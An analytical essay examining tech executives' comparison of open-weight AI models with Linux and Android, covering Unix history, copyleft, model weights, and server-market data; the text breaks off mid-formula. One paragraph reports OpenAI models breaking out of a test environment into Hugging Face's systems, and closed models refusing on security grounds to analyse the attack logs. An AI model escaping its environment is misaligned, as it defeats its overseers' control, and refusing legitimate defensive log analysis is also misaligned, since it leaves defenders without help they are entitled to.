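# The Linux and Android Analogy in Technology Executives' Arguments for Open AI Models

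## What are Linux, Android and open-weight models?

Linux is a freely licensed operating system kernel that now does much of the work companies once bought commercial versions of Unix to do. Android is Google's operating system for phones, and it builds on the Linux kernel. Several technology executives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, cite the history of Linux to predict that AI models anyone can download will displace the models companies keep to themselves, and that customers will no longer depend on a few suppliers. Some executives also cite Android as a precedent. Judging the comparison requires knowing what Linux, Android and AI models are, and especially what people receive when a company "opens" one of them.

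### Operating systems and source code

An operating system is the software that runs a computer and lets other programs use it. Android Authority describes its kernel as the core program that manages the processor, memory and networking for apps. When a word processor saves a file, for example, it sends the kernel a request to write the data to the disk. Every program depends on the requests its operating system accepts, so a program written for one system will often not run on another until somebody changes it.

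Programmers write software as source code, which consists of human-readable instructions. A compiler translates the source code into an executable, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Translating an executable back into source code is hard. Suppose an invoicing program sets the tax at 20 per cent of the price. Anyone who has the source code can change 20 to 21 and compile the program again. Someone who has only the executable would have to find the same instruction in a long run of numbers, without the names and comments that would help to locate it, and in practice waits for the vendor to make the change. A company that sells executables and keeps its source code private therefore also controls repairs and improvements.

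### Unix and lock-in

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie started Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. According to The Open Group (2016), which owns the Unix trademark, the 1975 version was the first to be widely available outside Bell Labs, and it gave rise to a separate line at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1980s computer makers developed commercial systems from one line or the other, and according to Living Internet, each vendor added features to set its product apart. Computerworld's *Unix turns 40* names IBM's AIX, Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX and Sun Microsystems' Solaris as the sturdiest survivors. "Unix" therefore refers to a family of systems sold by competing companies, and customers often had to spend a good deal of time and money to make those systems work together.

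That expense causes lock-in, a customer's dependence on one supplier because switching costs too much. For example, a manufacturer might have stock-control software that uses functions only HP-UX offers. If Sun offered machines that would save the firm $1.5 million over their working life, switching would still require it to rewrite parts of its software for Solaris, test the result and retrain its staff, at a cost of $2 million. The firm would stay with Hewlett-Packard, which could raise its charges by nearly $500,000 over the same period before the firm would gain by leaving. The firm would have chosen freely at every step, and rival suppliers would exist, but the cost of switching would protect Hewlett-Packard from their competition.

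### Linux, copyleft and forks

On 25 August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, told an internet discussion group that he was writing a free operating system. The notes titled *Linux* reproduce his message, in which he called the project "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu" (GNU was an older project to write a free system resembling Unix). Linux behaves like Unix, but Torvalds and the volunteers who joined him over the internet wrote the kernel from scratch instead of building on Bell Labs' Unix code. Strictly speaking, Linux is only the kernel. Most people install a complete system that combines the kernel with other software, which *About Linux Kernel*, an introduction on the project's website, calls a distribution.

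The licence matters as much to the comparison as the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel licensing rules* place the kernel under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0* (1991), anyone may run, copy, change and pass on the program. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license all of it on the same terms and supply the source code or a written offer of it. This kind of condition is called copyleft. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that without it, a middleman could take free code, add improvements and sell the result as a closed product. It adds that a programmer's employer may prefer to sell her improvements as a proprietary product, but once the employer learns that the law forbids this, it usually releases them rather than throw them away.

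Copyleft's duty to share applies only when somebody distributes the software, so a company that changes Linux and runs it only on its own servers may keep its changes private. The duty also doesn't extend to every program that runs on Linux. The Linux kernel documentation treats the interface through which programs send requests to the kernel as a boundary, and programs on the other side of it may carry any licence, including a proprietary one.

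A free licence also permits forks, which are independently developed versions that start from a copy of an existing project. FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD all grew from one free version of Berkeley's Unix. If the people in charge of an open project neglect it or take it in a direction its users dislike, others can copy the code and carry on without them. Forking requires programmers willing to maintain the copy for years, so the right to fork is more useful to some users than to others. How much its licence helped Linux prevail over the commercial Unix systems is a separate question.

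### Android

Android is a complete operating system for phones and other devices. Google publishes much of it as the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), whose source code anyone may download and modify for their own devices. AOSP's *Architecture overview* describes the system in layers. The kernel is at the bottom, followed by libraries and services that connect the hardware to the rest of the system, then the framework on which developers build apps, and finally the apps themselves. Google starts with a Linux kernel that the Linux developers support for several years and, as AOSP documents, adds patches specific to Android.

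The two precedents overlap because every Android phone runs a version of the Linux kernel. However, Google leads the development of Android but not of Linux. Most Android phones sold outside China also come with proprietary Google apps and programming interfaces that are not part of the Android Open Source Project (AOSP).

### Models and their weights

AI models differ from all of this software in one basic respect: nobody writes down the instructions that produce their answers. Programmers write the code that trains and runs a model, but what the model can do comes mostly from numbers that the training process sets. A toy example shows the division. Suppose a program predicts the price of a flat with this formula:

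price = *a* × floor area + *b* × number of rooms

The formula is source code written by a person, and the numbers *a* and *b* are weights. At the start, *a* might be 1,000 and *b* 5,000, which gives a price of 60,000 for a flat of 50 square metres with two rooms. That flat sold for 110,000. In training, a program compares the prediction with the sale price, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over many other sales. If the weights end up at 2,000 and 5,000, the prediction for the first flat is exactly right. Inference is using the finished weights to produce an answer, such as a price for a flat that has not yet sold. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and suits the model to a narrower task, for instance by using sales from a single town.

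Large language models work on the same principle with billions of weights, which set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model with fine-tuning and related methods. For example, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model can cost a tiny fraction of that, which is largely why outsiders want the weights.

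Weights do not include the data used to train a model. In the flat-price example, someone who receives the formula and the numbers 2,000 and 5,000 can price flats and adjust the numbers using new sales. But the recipient cannot tell from the two numbers which sales were used in training or whether some of those records were wrong, so they cannot correct the records and retrain the model from the start.

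### What a developer may release

A developer who publishes a model chooses what to publish with it. The weights are useless without inference code, the program that loads them and carries out the calculation. Training code and training data show how the developer arrived at the weights. A licence states what recipients may do with all of this. The usual labels correspond to different selections:

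| Part | Use to an outsider | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running and fine-tuning the model | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Inference code | Making the weights work | Withheld | Usually released | Released |
| Training code | Studying or repeating the training | Withheld | Often withheld | Released |
| Training data | Knowing what the model learned from | Withheld | Often withheld | Detailed description at least, with sources for data that others can obtain |
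| Licence | Knowing what is permitted | Terms of service | Varies, and may restrict use | Use, study, change and sharing for any purpose |

Access to closed models varies. Some are used only inside the developer's laboratory, while others are available through an app or an interface that customers' own software can call. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through such an interface, but they don't receive the weights and must use the company's service to run the fine-tuned model.

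The last column of the table follows the Open Source AI Definition of the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition borrows from the GPL, which defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The Initiative concludes that, for an AI system, this form consists of the weights, the code that trained and runs the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not release data they cannot lawfully share. Slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo and Amber as meeting the definition and Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing it.

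Llama is the model family behind much of the executives' argument. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta releases Llama's weights and inference code but not its training code, and that the licence has restrictive conditions. A restrictive licence is enough to keep a model from being open source, even when everything else is public. For example, the BigScience research project released the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM, but the licence limits what people may do with them.

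Executives often write "open source" where "open-weight" would be accurate. So do many others, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the phrase often overstates how much a developer has disclosed. People still dispute which parts of a model developers should have to release to call it open source. When Zuckerberg calls Llama open source, he means that others can download its weights.

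### How to judge an argument from analogy

The executives argue from an analogy between Linux and open-weight models, both of which anyone may copy and change. They reason that Linux displaced proprietary Unix and freed customers from lock-in, so open-weight models will displace closed ones and free their customers too.

The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that a good analogy needs a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case. Adding up similarities is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example in which being the same colour, among swans, has the same logical properties as being congruent, among line segments. Nobody infers that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do, since the similarity has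 nothing to do with the flocking. For Linux, Bartha's test requires evidence that free copying and outside contributions produced its success, rather than, say, cheap hardware or IBM's money. For AI, it requires checking that whatever made Linux succeed is also present.

Requiring evidence of a causal link may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve respects and points attracted laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve resemblances and the thirteenth, but his inference was still reasonable. However, Franklin had a long list of resemblances and wanted the analogy only as grounds for an experiment. The executives have one or two precedents and a short list of shared features, and companies and governments must decide before the outcome is known. The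 executives therefore need causal evidence more than Franklin did.

How much weight an analogy deserves depends on the conclusion it is used to support. An analogy can show that a possibility deserves serious attention without showing that it is likely. The claim that open models could displace closed ones, as Linux displaced Unix, needs only a plausible connection and no known obstacle, while the claim that they will do so needs much more support. Android strengthens either claim only if its success also came from openness rather than from Google's management.

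## What do executives claim when they compare AI with Linux and Android?

The best-known version of the comparison is Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published on 23 July 2024 along with its Llama 3.1 models. He writes that the big technology companies each paid to develop their own closed version of Unix, at a time when it was hard to imagine producing such advanced software any other way. In his account, Linux first gained users because developers could change its code and because it cost less, and it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He predicts that AI "will develop in a similar way".

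### Forecasts that open models will win

Zuckerberg wrote that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models in 2023, while Llama 3 could compete with the best models of 2024. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He also listed benefits that don't depend on Llama coming first. Developers could adapt the models, keep their data to themselves, avoid dependence on a closed vendor, and run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. More people could inspect the models for faults, and a small number of companies would not hold all the power. He mentioned phones only when noting that Linux underlies the operating systems of most mobile devices. These include Android, which he treated as another success for Linux rather than as a case with its own history.

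Ten months earlier, Zuckerberg had been more guarded. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he said that Meta's leaders were "not zealots", that the company did not open-source everything, and that closed models were good too.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same argument that month to the US Senate's intelligence committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he named Linux among the open programs on which the internet and all cloud services run. He argued that one open model could become an industry standard that many companies would build on instead of each developing its own. But he added that not every model can or should be open, and that proprietary models have a role.

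By 8 July 2025, LeCun, still at Meta, was predicting that open platforms would dominate. In the interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him how many foundation models (large general models that others adapt) the world would be using in three to five years. LeCun expected one or two dominant open platforms and two or three proprietary ones serving niches, as in the market for operating systems. He said almost every computer already runs Linux, apart from some desktops and "a few iPhones". That claim is far more plausible for servers and phones than for desktop computers, most of which run Windows. Whether Linux "won" depends a good deal on which machines you count, and the same will be true of models.

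LeCun made his strongest version of the argument in June 2026, in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. He had left Meta by then, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In the transcript published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he recalls that in the late 1990s anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell, Hewlett-Packard or others, and run those companies' own operating systems on them. He said this was "completely wiped out" in the early 2000s, when people turned to commodity hardware and open-source software, and that the same thing is going to happen in AI. He added that a phone very likely runs an open-source operating system "unless you have an iPhone" and connects to towers whose software is based on Linux.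 He argued that the market prefers open platforms because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. He called the shift to open-source AI inevitable and urged governments to speed it up.

LeCun's account of the history is imprecise. Dell is an odd name on his list, since it sold standard PC hardware and gained from the shift to commodity machines. Commercial Unix also outlasted the early 2000s, since Computerworld's list of survivors dates from 2009. The decline was in a way of selling computers, and it was slower than LeCun implies. A more important problem is that he credits two causes at once. If cheap hardware was the main cause, the parallel in AI would be a fall in the price of computing, which might help closed developers as much as open ones.

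In the keynote, LeCun also described how open models would catch up, by a method that has little to do with how Linux grew. He conceded that the language models individual countries build are "good" but "not great", and that many countries have lost or are losing the race to build them because of the computing power required. He proposes Project Tapestry, a consortium he helped to start after failing to persuade Meta's leadership to adopt the idea. Each participant would train on its own data with its own computers and share only the resulting numbers, which the project would combine into one global model. LeCun thinks such a model could surpass the proprietary ones. Tapestry held its first workshop in May 2026, so the project had barely begun when he called the victory of open AI inevitable the following month.

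LeCun has also used the Unix vendors as a warning to particular companies. The chapter list in PodRocket's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* includes the heading "OpenAI Is the Next Sun Microsystems".

### Appeals to open source without that forecast

Other executives invoke the same history without predicting that closed models will lose. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, compared OpenClaw with Linux at his company's annual conference on 16 March 2026. OpenClaw, a program by Peter Steinberger, turns a language model into an agent that can use files and tools, schedule jobs, divide a request into steps and send messages. In *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) called it the most popular open-source project in history and said that within weeks it had exceeded what Linux did in 30 years, but he did not say what he was counting.

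OpenClaw is source code rather than a model, so in one respect it resembles Linux more closely than any set of weights does. Its popularity is poor evidence about model weights, because the program has to call a language model that somebody else has trained, and the user may connect it to a closed one.

Huang's other comparisons make it clearer that he meant companies would have to plan around OpenClaw. He likened it to Windows, to the web-page language HTML and to Kubernetes, an open system for managing programs across many servers. Companies had to plan around all three, but Windows is proprietary, so openness can't be what they have in common. The same week, he told analysts that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy "just as we all had our Linux strategy", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). He also predicted at those meetings that the entire information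 technology industry would become resellers of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models. He said the aim for Nvidia's own open models was to be near the frontier, not necessarily the best in the world.

A much larger group of companies appealed to open-source history on 24 July 2026, in an open letter to American policymakers prompted by a dispute about Chinese models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that Michael Kratsios of the White House had that week accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model, here Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt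 to prevent restrictions on open-weight models and credited Microsoft with organising it.

The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries 25 signatures, including those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, but according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270 organisations by 3 August and includes Amazon, AMD, SpaceX and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Microsoft has since stopped adding names, and Anthropic is not on the list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release, and the signatories concede that developers cannot control released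 weights.

The signatories begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight corporate control. They say that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military and federal agencies use, and that the country faces "a similar choice" with AI. Their argument does not mention Linux by name, and the word appears only in the Linux Foundation's signature.

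Unlike LeCun, the signatories present a choice rather than a forecast. They write that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion", and ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also don't expect open models to take over all the work. They want organisations to reserve the most capable systems for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised models for everything else. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X and commented that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, The Next Web reported. This helps explain how OpenAI and Google could sign a letter that calls on policymakers to protect open models, since nothing in it requires closed ones to fail.

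David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In the 1980s he worked next door to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and argued with him for about two years before deciding Stallman was right. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) credits open development with GNU/Linux, which he says now powers most of the internet. But he thinks AI is becoming less open. The most advanced models are closed, and the developers of today's celebrated open models withhold the training code and data and have not promised to release their best future systems. Siegel wants governments and philanthropists to fund open AI because he does not expect the market to deliver it. His nonprofit, Open Athena, signed the July letter.

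Zuckerberg has stopped using the precedent, at least in his longest recent statement. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, does not mention Linux, Unix or Android. He bases his argument instead on the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He still claims, as in the older argument, that open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find their faults. He also still calls open source a force against centralisation, and says that Meta will soon resume releasing some open models. But he now predicts a smaller share of global AI use for open models than he did before, describing it as "a large percent".

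The new argument depends less on open weights than the old one did. Everybody could get a superintelligent lawyer through a closed service, and much of the essay describes agents that Meta would provide free or at a low price. Open weights are necessary only if one also worries about the power of whoever runs the service. Zuckerberg seems to worry about this, since he promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, but that promise is a different remedy from letting people run the model themselves.

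### Four claims in one comparison

In these statements, executives use the comparison with Linux to support a prediction about which models will win, a promise to customers, a claim about safety and a claim about power. Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others.

Executives predict that open models will catch up with closed ones and then displace them. But open models could become the most used without catching up in ability. For example, a closed model might remain the best at designing drugs while open models answered most customer-service questions, and so had most of the use, because they cost a tenth as much. Zuckerberg's history of Linux allows for this, because in it Linux spread while it was still inferior. LeCun sometimes sets a higher bar. In the 2026 keynote he said that people will simply use the best system available, which means an open model has to surpass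 its rivals before it can win. Zuckerberg leans the same way in his 2026 essay. He argues that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, an open model that trails by a few months is at a disadvantage that he played down in his 2024 letter.

Executives promise customers that open models will let them avoid lock-in. The July 2026 signatories describe a company that fears becoming tied to one provider or losing the knowledge it has built up. Suppose a hospital pays one firm $200,000 a year to host an open-weight model that the hospital has fine-tuned to summarise patients' notes. If the firm raises its price to $300,000, the hospital can copy the same weights to another host. If the hospital had fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's service, it would have no weights to copy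 and would have to start again with another model. Customers can get this benefit even if open models don't displace anything, provided that one of them is good enough for the task. However, the hospital may still depend on the first firm for record-keeping software or security approvals that do not move with the weights.

The safety claim is that many reviewers find more faults than a few do. Digital Watch records two answers LeCun gave when Thompson asked for evidence that this applies to AI. The first was that the software of the internet and the mobile networks is open because it is safer, with "more eyeballs" on it and faster repairs. The second was that outside researchers have carried out many safety studies that would have been very difficult without models they could run and modify. The second answer is better because it is directly about AI and doesn't depend on the comparison with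 Linux. It shows that openness helps people find faults, but not that anyone can repair a fault in a set of weights as quickly as a programmer can correct a line of code, or that people who already hold the faulty weights will replace them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face's staff used open models that they could run themselves. Zuckerberg cites this use of open models immediately after his remark about the many people who find faults in open systems, but nobody in this case found a fault in an open model. The case is a good argument for open weights because the defenders needed a capable tool that a supplier could not withhold. It therefore supports the promise of independence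 from suppliers rather than the claim about reviewers.

LeCun returns most often to the claim about power. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, recorded while he was at Meta, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. According to the United Nations, he addressed governments' concern about a handful of companies controlling their citizens' "digital diet" at the Security Council in December 2024, and offered Meta's free models in response. He argues that people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

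Yet he also expects only one or two open platforms to dominate. These two positions are compatible if many groups can adapt a shared model to their own languages and values, as many companies build different products on Linux. There would then be many different assistants built on one or two models. Whoever trains a shared model would still choose most of its data and decide when, or whether, to release the next one. Project Tapestry is an attempt to spread those decisions among its members. When one company trains a model and gives it away, that company still makes those decisions, so the claim about power depends on who trains the model as well as on whether it is open.

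### The argument as numbered premises

None of the executives spells out every step of the argument from Linux's history to AI's future. The version reconstructed below is the strongest one, in which open models win and bring the other benefits with them. Each premise is listed with the kind of evidence that would test it.

1. Linux displaced proprietary Unix. Figures for server sales and for the systems that servers actually ran would show when this happened and how completely.
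2. It did so mainly because anyone could copy, change and improve it. The free Berkeley systems, such as FreeBSD, make a useful check. They were also open and also ran on cheap hardware, so if Linux spread much further, something besides openness must have helped it.
3. The same openness freed customers from lock-in, made the software safer and kept control out of a few hands. The relevant evidence is what it costs to leave a Linux supplier, how quickly maintainers find and repair faults, and who decides what goes into Linux and Android.
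4. Open-weight models have the features that did this work for Linux. The test is whether outsiders have improved released models, and whether those improvements have gone into the next version for everyone to use.
5. Somebody will keep paying to train strong models and will keep releasing them. Training budgets, the sponsors' ways of earning money and their record of releases all bear on this.
6. No other difference between software and models breaks the connection. One candidate is that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, which might lead governments to restrict releases or developers to stop them. Evidence of serious misuse, and of how governments respond to it, would count here.
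7. Therefore open models will displace closed ones and bring the same benefits. The conclusion can be tested directly too, by following the gap in ability between the best open and closed models, the share of AI work that each kind does, and what customers pay to switch.

The executives talk mostly about the first three premises, which concern the past. Critics of the comparison usually attack the fourth premise, because programmers cannot read and correct a model's weights the way they can source code. The fifth is easy to overlook because in 2024 Zuckerberg was both making the argument and paying for the models. Volunteers could write the first versions of Linux on ordinary computers, but nobody trains a leading model that way. LeCun's turn to an international consortium suggests that he sees this problem.

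The weaker claims depend on fewer of these steps. A customer can escape lock-in if one adequate open model exists and more than one company can host it, regardless of what happened to Unix and even if closed models stay ahead. Researchers can study released weights whether or not their findings reach the next version. The forecast that open models will win depends on nearly all of the steps, and Huang, Siegel and the July signatories leave that forecast out of their comparisons.

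## How did Linux displace proprietary Unix?

Linux replaced proprietary Unix over about fifteen years, spreading first on web servers and supercomputers and later on the machines that run companies' databases and accounts. But while Unix declined, Windows gained more of the server market's revenue than Linux did. Windows is proprietary, so the decline of Unix is not by itself evidence that open software displaces proprietary software.

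### Rival versions of Unix and the start of Linux

Unix's source code was fairly open at first. A 1956 legal settlement barred AT&T from the computer business, so Bell Labs licensed the system to universities with its source code and without support. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) lists the price as $150 to $800, with no royalties. University programmers changed the code to suit their own machines, and a group at Berkeley began releasing its own versions in 1977.

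Computer makers built products on both the AT&T and Berkeley versions of Unix. According to *Open Source Standardization* (West and Dedrick, 2001), the two versions accepted different requests from programs, so a customer could not simply recompile its own software to move from one to the other. In 1981 the IEEE, an engineers' association, began work on POSIX, a common set of requests that every version would accept. The US government made POSIX a condition for many of its computer purchases, and the rival camps of Unix makers agreed on a shared standard in 1989, though each still sold its own system.

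POSIX also helped people outside those companies, because a public interface let anyone write a compatible system without seeing AT&T's code. Torvalds announced his in August 1991, and by the end of 1992 he and a few dozen programmers had a working system that people could download for free. The GNU project supplied much of the software around the kernel. Linux ran on ordinary PCs with Intel processors, while the Unix makers mostly sold their systems with their own, more expensive machines.

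When the web arrived, companies suddenly needed servers, the computers that send pages and files to other computers, and many had no older web software to replace. West and Dedrick cite an estimate by the research firm IDC that internet uses accounted for 40 per cent of spending on Linux servers in 1999. Internet providers also liked being able to fix security holes themselves instead of waiting for a vendor's next update. From about 1998, IBM, Oracle and other established suppliers adapted their business software to Linux, and in December 2000 IBM promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

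### When Linux overtook Unix

The date when Linux displaced proprietary Unix depends on whether one counts units shipped or revenue. All the figures in the table are IDC's. West and Dedrick reprint the shares of units shipped. The revenue shares come from Prickett Morgan's *Linux and Windows Server Sales Outpace the Market in Q4* (2008) and InternetNews' *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (2012).

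| Period | Measure | Unix | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Units shipped | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| 1998 | Units shipped | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 2000 | Units shipped | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| Last quarter of 2007 | Revenue | 33% | 12.7% | 36.6% |
| First quarter of 2012 | Revenue | 18.3% | 20.7% | 50.2% |

Linux passed Unix in units in 1999 but was still far behind in revenue at the end of 2007, because Unix machines cost so much more. Unix's share fell in the 1990s even as its shipments grew, because the whole market grew faster. Between 1995 and 2000, Unix shipments rose from about 550,000 to about 850,000, while the market went from 2.2 million units to 6.1 million. Linux went from almost nothing to about 1.6 million, so at first it mostly won new business. Unix sales collapsed later. Unix revenue was $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX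 Falls in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013) reports only $1.3 billion for the third quarter of 2013. By then Linux servers brought in $3.4 billion and Windows servers $6.1 billion.

*Server Slam* (Burt, 2006) reported that Windows had passed Unix in revenue in the last quarter of 2005. Between the two revenue rows of the table, Unix's share fell by nearly 15 percentage points, while Windows gained almost 14 and Linux 8. *Network Effects, Switching Costs, and Underlying Preferences in Operating Systems for Servers* (Hong and Rezende, 2006) also found more switching to Windows than to Linux, using yearly survey data on more than 100,000 American establishments from 2000 to 2004. In an average year, about 1 per cent of those with servers switched to Windows from the group of systems that includes Unix, and about 0.3 per cent switched from that group to Linux. Counting establishments understates Linux, since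 an internet company with thousands of Linux machines counts once. Sales figures understate it too, because a customer can install one free copy as often as it likes.

Linux displaced proprietary Unix completely only in supercomputing. The TOP500 project has listed the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993, and *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run* (Hemsoth, 2013) reports that Unix once ran 96 per cent of them. Linux first appeared on the list in 1998, according to Clark, and ran half of the machines by 2004. Linux Magazine's *Top 500* counted 426 machines running Linux, 30 running Unix and 6 running Windows in November 2007. The Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World’s Fastest Supercomputers* (2017) announced ten years later that Linux ran all 500.

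### Which causes does the evidence support?

The strongest evidence is that Linux displaced proprietary Unix because it ran on cheap hardware and was compatible with Unix. Its price also mattered, especially to buyers with many machines. The evidence that copyleft helped is much weaker than people often assume, and companies began funding Linux too late to explain its early growth.

Cheap hardware explains much of the fall of Unix, whichever system replaced it. PC makers produced x86 (Intel-compatible) processors in such numbers that no maker of specialised Unix machines could match their cost. West and Dedrick report that in September 1999 users had built almost 40 per cent of installed Linux servers themselves. By 2007, x86 machines made up 7.6 million of the 8 million servers sold and slightly more than half of the revenue, according to Prickett Morgan. Windows also grew on this hardware,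 although it was not open. The exception is supercomputers, where Windows could also run on Intel chips but was hardly adopted.

The Linux Foundation's *20 Years of Top500 Data Show Linux’s Role in Supercomputing Breakthroughs* attributes that exception to Linux's low cost and to researchers' freedom to adapt it to unusual designs. The Foundation exists to promote Linux, but the explanation is plausible. Commercial vendors commonly charged for each node, or linked computer, in a machine. At $300 a node, a laboratory with 2,000 nodes would pay $600,000 and still depend on the vendor to adapt the system to its design. A laboratory that supported its own Linux would pay no licence fee and could make the changes itself.

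West and Dedrick (2006), in *Scope and Timing of Deployment*, found that organisations adopting Linux were interested mainly in its low price and much less in its open-source origins. The retailer Home Depot similarly liked having no fee for each terminal. The finding fits less well with Zuckerberg's account, which puts developers' freedom to change the code first.

Compatibility determined how much a buyer had to give up to save that money. Linux never complied fully with POSIX, but Prickett Morgan notes that a Unix program usually needed only recompiling to run on it. Twenty years of Unix software, university courses and administrators' skills therefore carried over. Hong and Rezende's results suggest how valuable this was. They separated the cost of switching systems from establishments' preference for the system they already had. Among information businesses in 2000–2002, the estimated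 effect of already using Linux fell from 2.64 to 1.03 once they accounted for preferences. Ignoring preferences would therefore have exaggerated switching costs, though switching was still costly.

Desktop computers show most clearly how much compatibility mattered. Linux was just as free on desktops, with the same licence and the same Intel hardware, yet West and Dedrick put its share of desktop and notebook PCs in 2000 at about 1 per cent, against 92 per cent for Windows. Users wanted to run Windows programs and exchange files with other Windows users. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Unix programs could be recompiled to run on Linux, but nobody could do the same with the many Windows programs, whose makers mostly kept the source code private.

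The free Berkeley systems are the best test of copyleft's effect, because they were as open as Linux and could run on the same PCs. Hong and Rezende found that a negligible share of establishments used them. One possible reason is that the Berkeley licence let companies keep their improvements private. Apple built part of Mac OS X on Berkeley code and kept its new user interface closed, and Microsoft put FreeBSD's networking code into Windows. Linux's copyleft licence assured IBM that Hewlett-Packard could not sell an improved version of IBM's contributions while keeping the improvements private.

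However, the Berkeley systems differed from Linux in other ways. Their developers had to fight for the right to release code free of AT&T's claims, and small teams controlled the work, while Torvalds took contributions from anyone. Copyleft may have helped hold Linux together, but an open project could dominate its market without it. Apache, a web server program whose licence allowed closed derivatives, ran about 60 per cent of web servers in 2000.

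Modular code, which lets a programmer change one part without understanding the whole, made it easier for competitors to contribute. A computer maker could write the code for its own hardware without asking a rival's permission. *How open is open enough* (West, 2003) describes the result as a shift in control: Unix and Windows had moved power from hardware makers to the owners of operating systems, but Linux let users and competitors influence the direction of the system they shared. Modularity's effect on the growth of Linux is less certain, and Hong and Rezende say only that it was "probably" a reason for the project's popularity.

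An open source project can have many contributors while a small group writes most of the new code. Three leading Apache developers estimated that such a project needs a core of at most 15 people, who write more than 80 per cent of the new functions. They estimated that about ten times as many people repair defects, and ten times as many again report them. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat summarise their study in the paper discussed below.

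Linux already had 27 per cent of server shipments in the year IBM announced its billion-dollar investment, so IBM's money can't have caused that share. West and Dedrick still consider the backing of established suppliers vital to the next stage of adoption, because banks and retailers wanted a support contract and somebody to hold responsible when a system failed. IBM expected to earn its money back on hardware and services.

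### When can a free system drive out a paid one?

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Linux and Windows mathematically. A duopoly is a market with two suppliers, and this one is "mixed" because Microsoft maximises its profit over time, while Linux is always free and nobody plans its strategy.

In each period a new group of users arrives, and each user either buys Windows at price *p* or takes Linux. Let *q* be the share who buy Windows. Past users still help their system, because they report faults and attract makers of other programs, but their influence fades at a rate *d*. If *W* and *L* are the remaining influence of past Windows and Linux users, the lead of Windows is

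*y* = *W* − *s* × *L*

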